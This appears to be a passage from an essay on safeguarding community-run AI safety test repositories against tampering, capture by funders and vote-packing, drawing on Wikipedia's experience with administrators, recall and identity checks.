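Wohnig and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Before a test, its keepers publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code that a computer calculates from the text and that changes if anyone alters a word. They later publish a random sample, and reviewers check it against the codes. If someone has secretly replaced k of N questions and the keepers reveal r of them, the chance of catching at least one replacement is

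1 − C(N − k, r) / C(N, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Suppose a faction replaces 10 questions out of 200. Revealing 20 would catch it about 66 per cent of the time, and revealing 40 would catch it about 90 per cent of the time. But the project then has to write 40 new questions, because the old ones are no longer secret.

Hashes can prove that nobody changed the test, but not that the original questions were fair or that nobody gave a developer an early copy. Someone outside the project should also choose the sample, since a faction that chose it could leave out its own replacements.

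### Rules that keep people out

All these safeguards take up volunteers' time, and some discourage people from volunteering. According to earlier research summarised by Asikin-Garmager and colleagues, Wikipedia automated and formalised its screening of newcomers to fight vandalism. This unintentionally made it harder to take part and probably contributed to the fall in active editors.

This important warning concerns rules for newcomers, whereas Croatian Wikipedia lacked rules for officers. Limiting how long administrators may block someone need not add to what a first-time contributor has to read.

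Rules for officers also burden the people who might take the job. Among qualified editors who weren't interested in becoming administrators, 66 per cent preferred to edit, 55 per cent thought the work took too much time, and 35 per cent worried about conflict. Few blamed the selection process, but those who did were emphatic, and one former administrator called it "the worst week of my life".

Nearly 96 per cent of the administrators surveyed had experienced conflict in the role, and 69 per cent reported abuse or harassment. Recall gives people another way to retaliate against an administrator who has annoyed them, and frequent re-elections would repeat a process that many found hard the first time. No one has yet measured well how many candidates recall has put off. English Wikipedia appointed more administrators after introducing it, but it introduced the new elections at about the same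 time. The survey may miss some of the harm because the researchers did not interview former administrators who had left on bad terms.

Rules also tend to outlive their usefulness. Lodewijk, who has edited Dutch Wikipedia since 2005, argues in The Signpost that communities can add rules quite easily but struggle to rewrite them. A discussion with 150 participants counts as well attended on English Wikipedia, but on a small edition a handful of regulars may be the entire community, so any proposal for change looks like criticism of something they built. A young project should write few rules and give the riskier ones an expiry date, as the World Science Fiction Society did with its new way of counting nominations.

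### Rules in the wrong hands

In a 2025 article, also summarised in The Signpost, Viktorija Car and Dijana Šobota describe the Croatian administrators as turning Wikipedia's policies on neutrality and verifiability against people who disagreed with them. The administrators did not need to abolish the rules, and a new code of conduct would have given such a group another rule to accuse opponents of breaking. This is a strong argument for writing the limits on officers before the rules for everyone else.

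Even a well-run community faces the problem when it disciplines a critic. Wikipedia banned Sanger after he had spent two years attacking its approach to neutrality and its judgements about sources. He responded with an article calling administrators "an anonymous mob with practically unlimited power". The grounds for the ban included canvassing, which is fairly specific, and not being there "to constructively build the encyclopedia", which could describe almost any persistent critic.

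English Wikipedia gave Sanger more protection than the Croatian group gave its opponents. The discussion and the reasons were public, so readers who disagree with the decision can still see how the editors reached it. When people objected that the procedure had been cut short, a second administrator reinstated the ban only after the discussion had run its full time.

### Names and safety

Wohnig and colleagues criticise AI evaluations for having no identity checks. Checks would make sockpuppets much harder to use and help enforce conflict-of-interest rules, but they would also exclude people who can't safely give their names. Saudi Arabia arrested two physicians who edited Wikipedia, one of whom was released in 2025, according to The Signpost. Because of the danger, Asikin-Garmager and colleagues contacted only those former administrators of Russian Wikipedia who were outside Russia.

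Contributors to AI tests may have less to fear from the police, but someone who reports a fault in their employer's model could lose their job. A project could ask an outside organisation, such as a university, to confirm privately that each voter is a different person and to publish only whether each voter works for an AI developer. The organisation would hold a list of names that others might steal or demand, so it should keep as little information as possible and delete the list after each vote.

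### A repository with three maintainers

A public repository of AI safety tests might have three maintainers, one funder and forty contributors. Most contributors would have sent in one or two changes, and about fifteen would be regulars. The project wouldn't have the people or money for a conduct committee, a full-time auditor or an election every year, so the order in which it adopts safeguards would matter a lot.

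A community with three maintainers should start by requiring two of them to approve each release and each change to a scoring rule. All three should be able to recover the accounts. Otherwise, one dishonest maintainer, or someone who stole a maintainer's account, could alter every test in an afternoon. Requiring two approvals slows work, especially when one maintainer is away, so harmless changes such as spelling corrections can go through with one.

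The funder comes next because it already has more power over the project than any group of contributors. The grant agreement should be public and should say that the funder has no vote on which tests to include and no early access to hidden questions. It should also settle who owns the name, the web address and the accounts if the grant ends. The funder could still leave, and a second funder would protect the project more than any clause in the agreement. But these terms take only a few days to negotiate, and they are much easier to get before the money arrives.

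The same week, the maintainers should list their employers and start a public log of decisions, with a one-sentence explanation for each rejected test. Maintainers should not approve tests they wrote or decide disputes about their employers' models. With only three maintainers, this rule will soon leave too few reviewers. If one writes a test and another works for a company whose model does badly on it, only one is left to approve it, and the project will have to borrow a reviewer from the regular contributors.

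Because of that shortage, any spare money is best spent on a fourth maintainer. The project should publish what it expects of candidates, such as six months of useful contributions and some reviewing of other people's tests, and invite applications instead of waiting for a maintainer to sponsor a friend. An impostor could meet these conditions, but would still need a second person to approve each release.

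Elections and recall can wait until these measures are in place, because such a small group of voters is easy to outnumber. Suppose all fifteen regulars vote and a maintainer needs 60 per cent to stay. Seven votes against would remove the maintainer, since the other eight make up only 53 per cent. A company could supply those seven voters by asking some of its engineers to contribute for a few months. If the rules counted at most two votes from any employer, the maintainer would stay by eight votes to two. That cap depends on people disclosing their employers honestly, which is another reason to establish disclosure first.

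Until then, the project needs someone outside it to hear complaints about its maintainers. It could arrange with a similar repository for each to name one person to hear the other's appeals. The maintainers would publish each decision and either follow it or explain publicly why they did not. The two projects might go easy on each other, but complaints would at least reach someone the accused maintainer did not appoint.

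Replication can start small, with contributors who did not write the tests rerunning a random tenth of them once a year, along with any test that a company or regulator has begun to cite. The project should not check anyone's identity at this stage, because sockpuppets gain little where there are no elections, and requiring names might drive away the people most willing to report problems.
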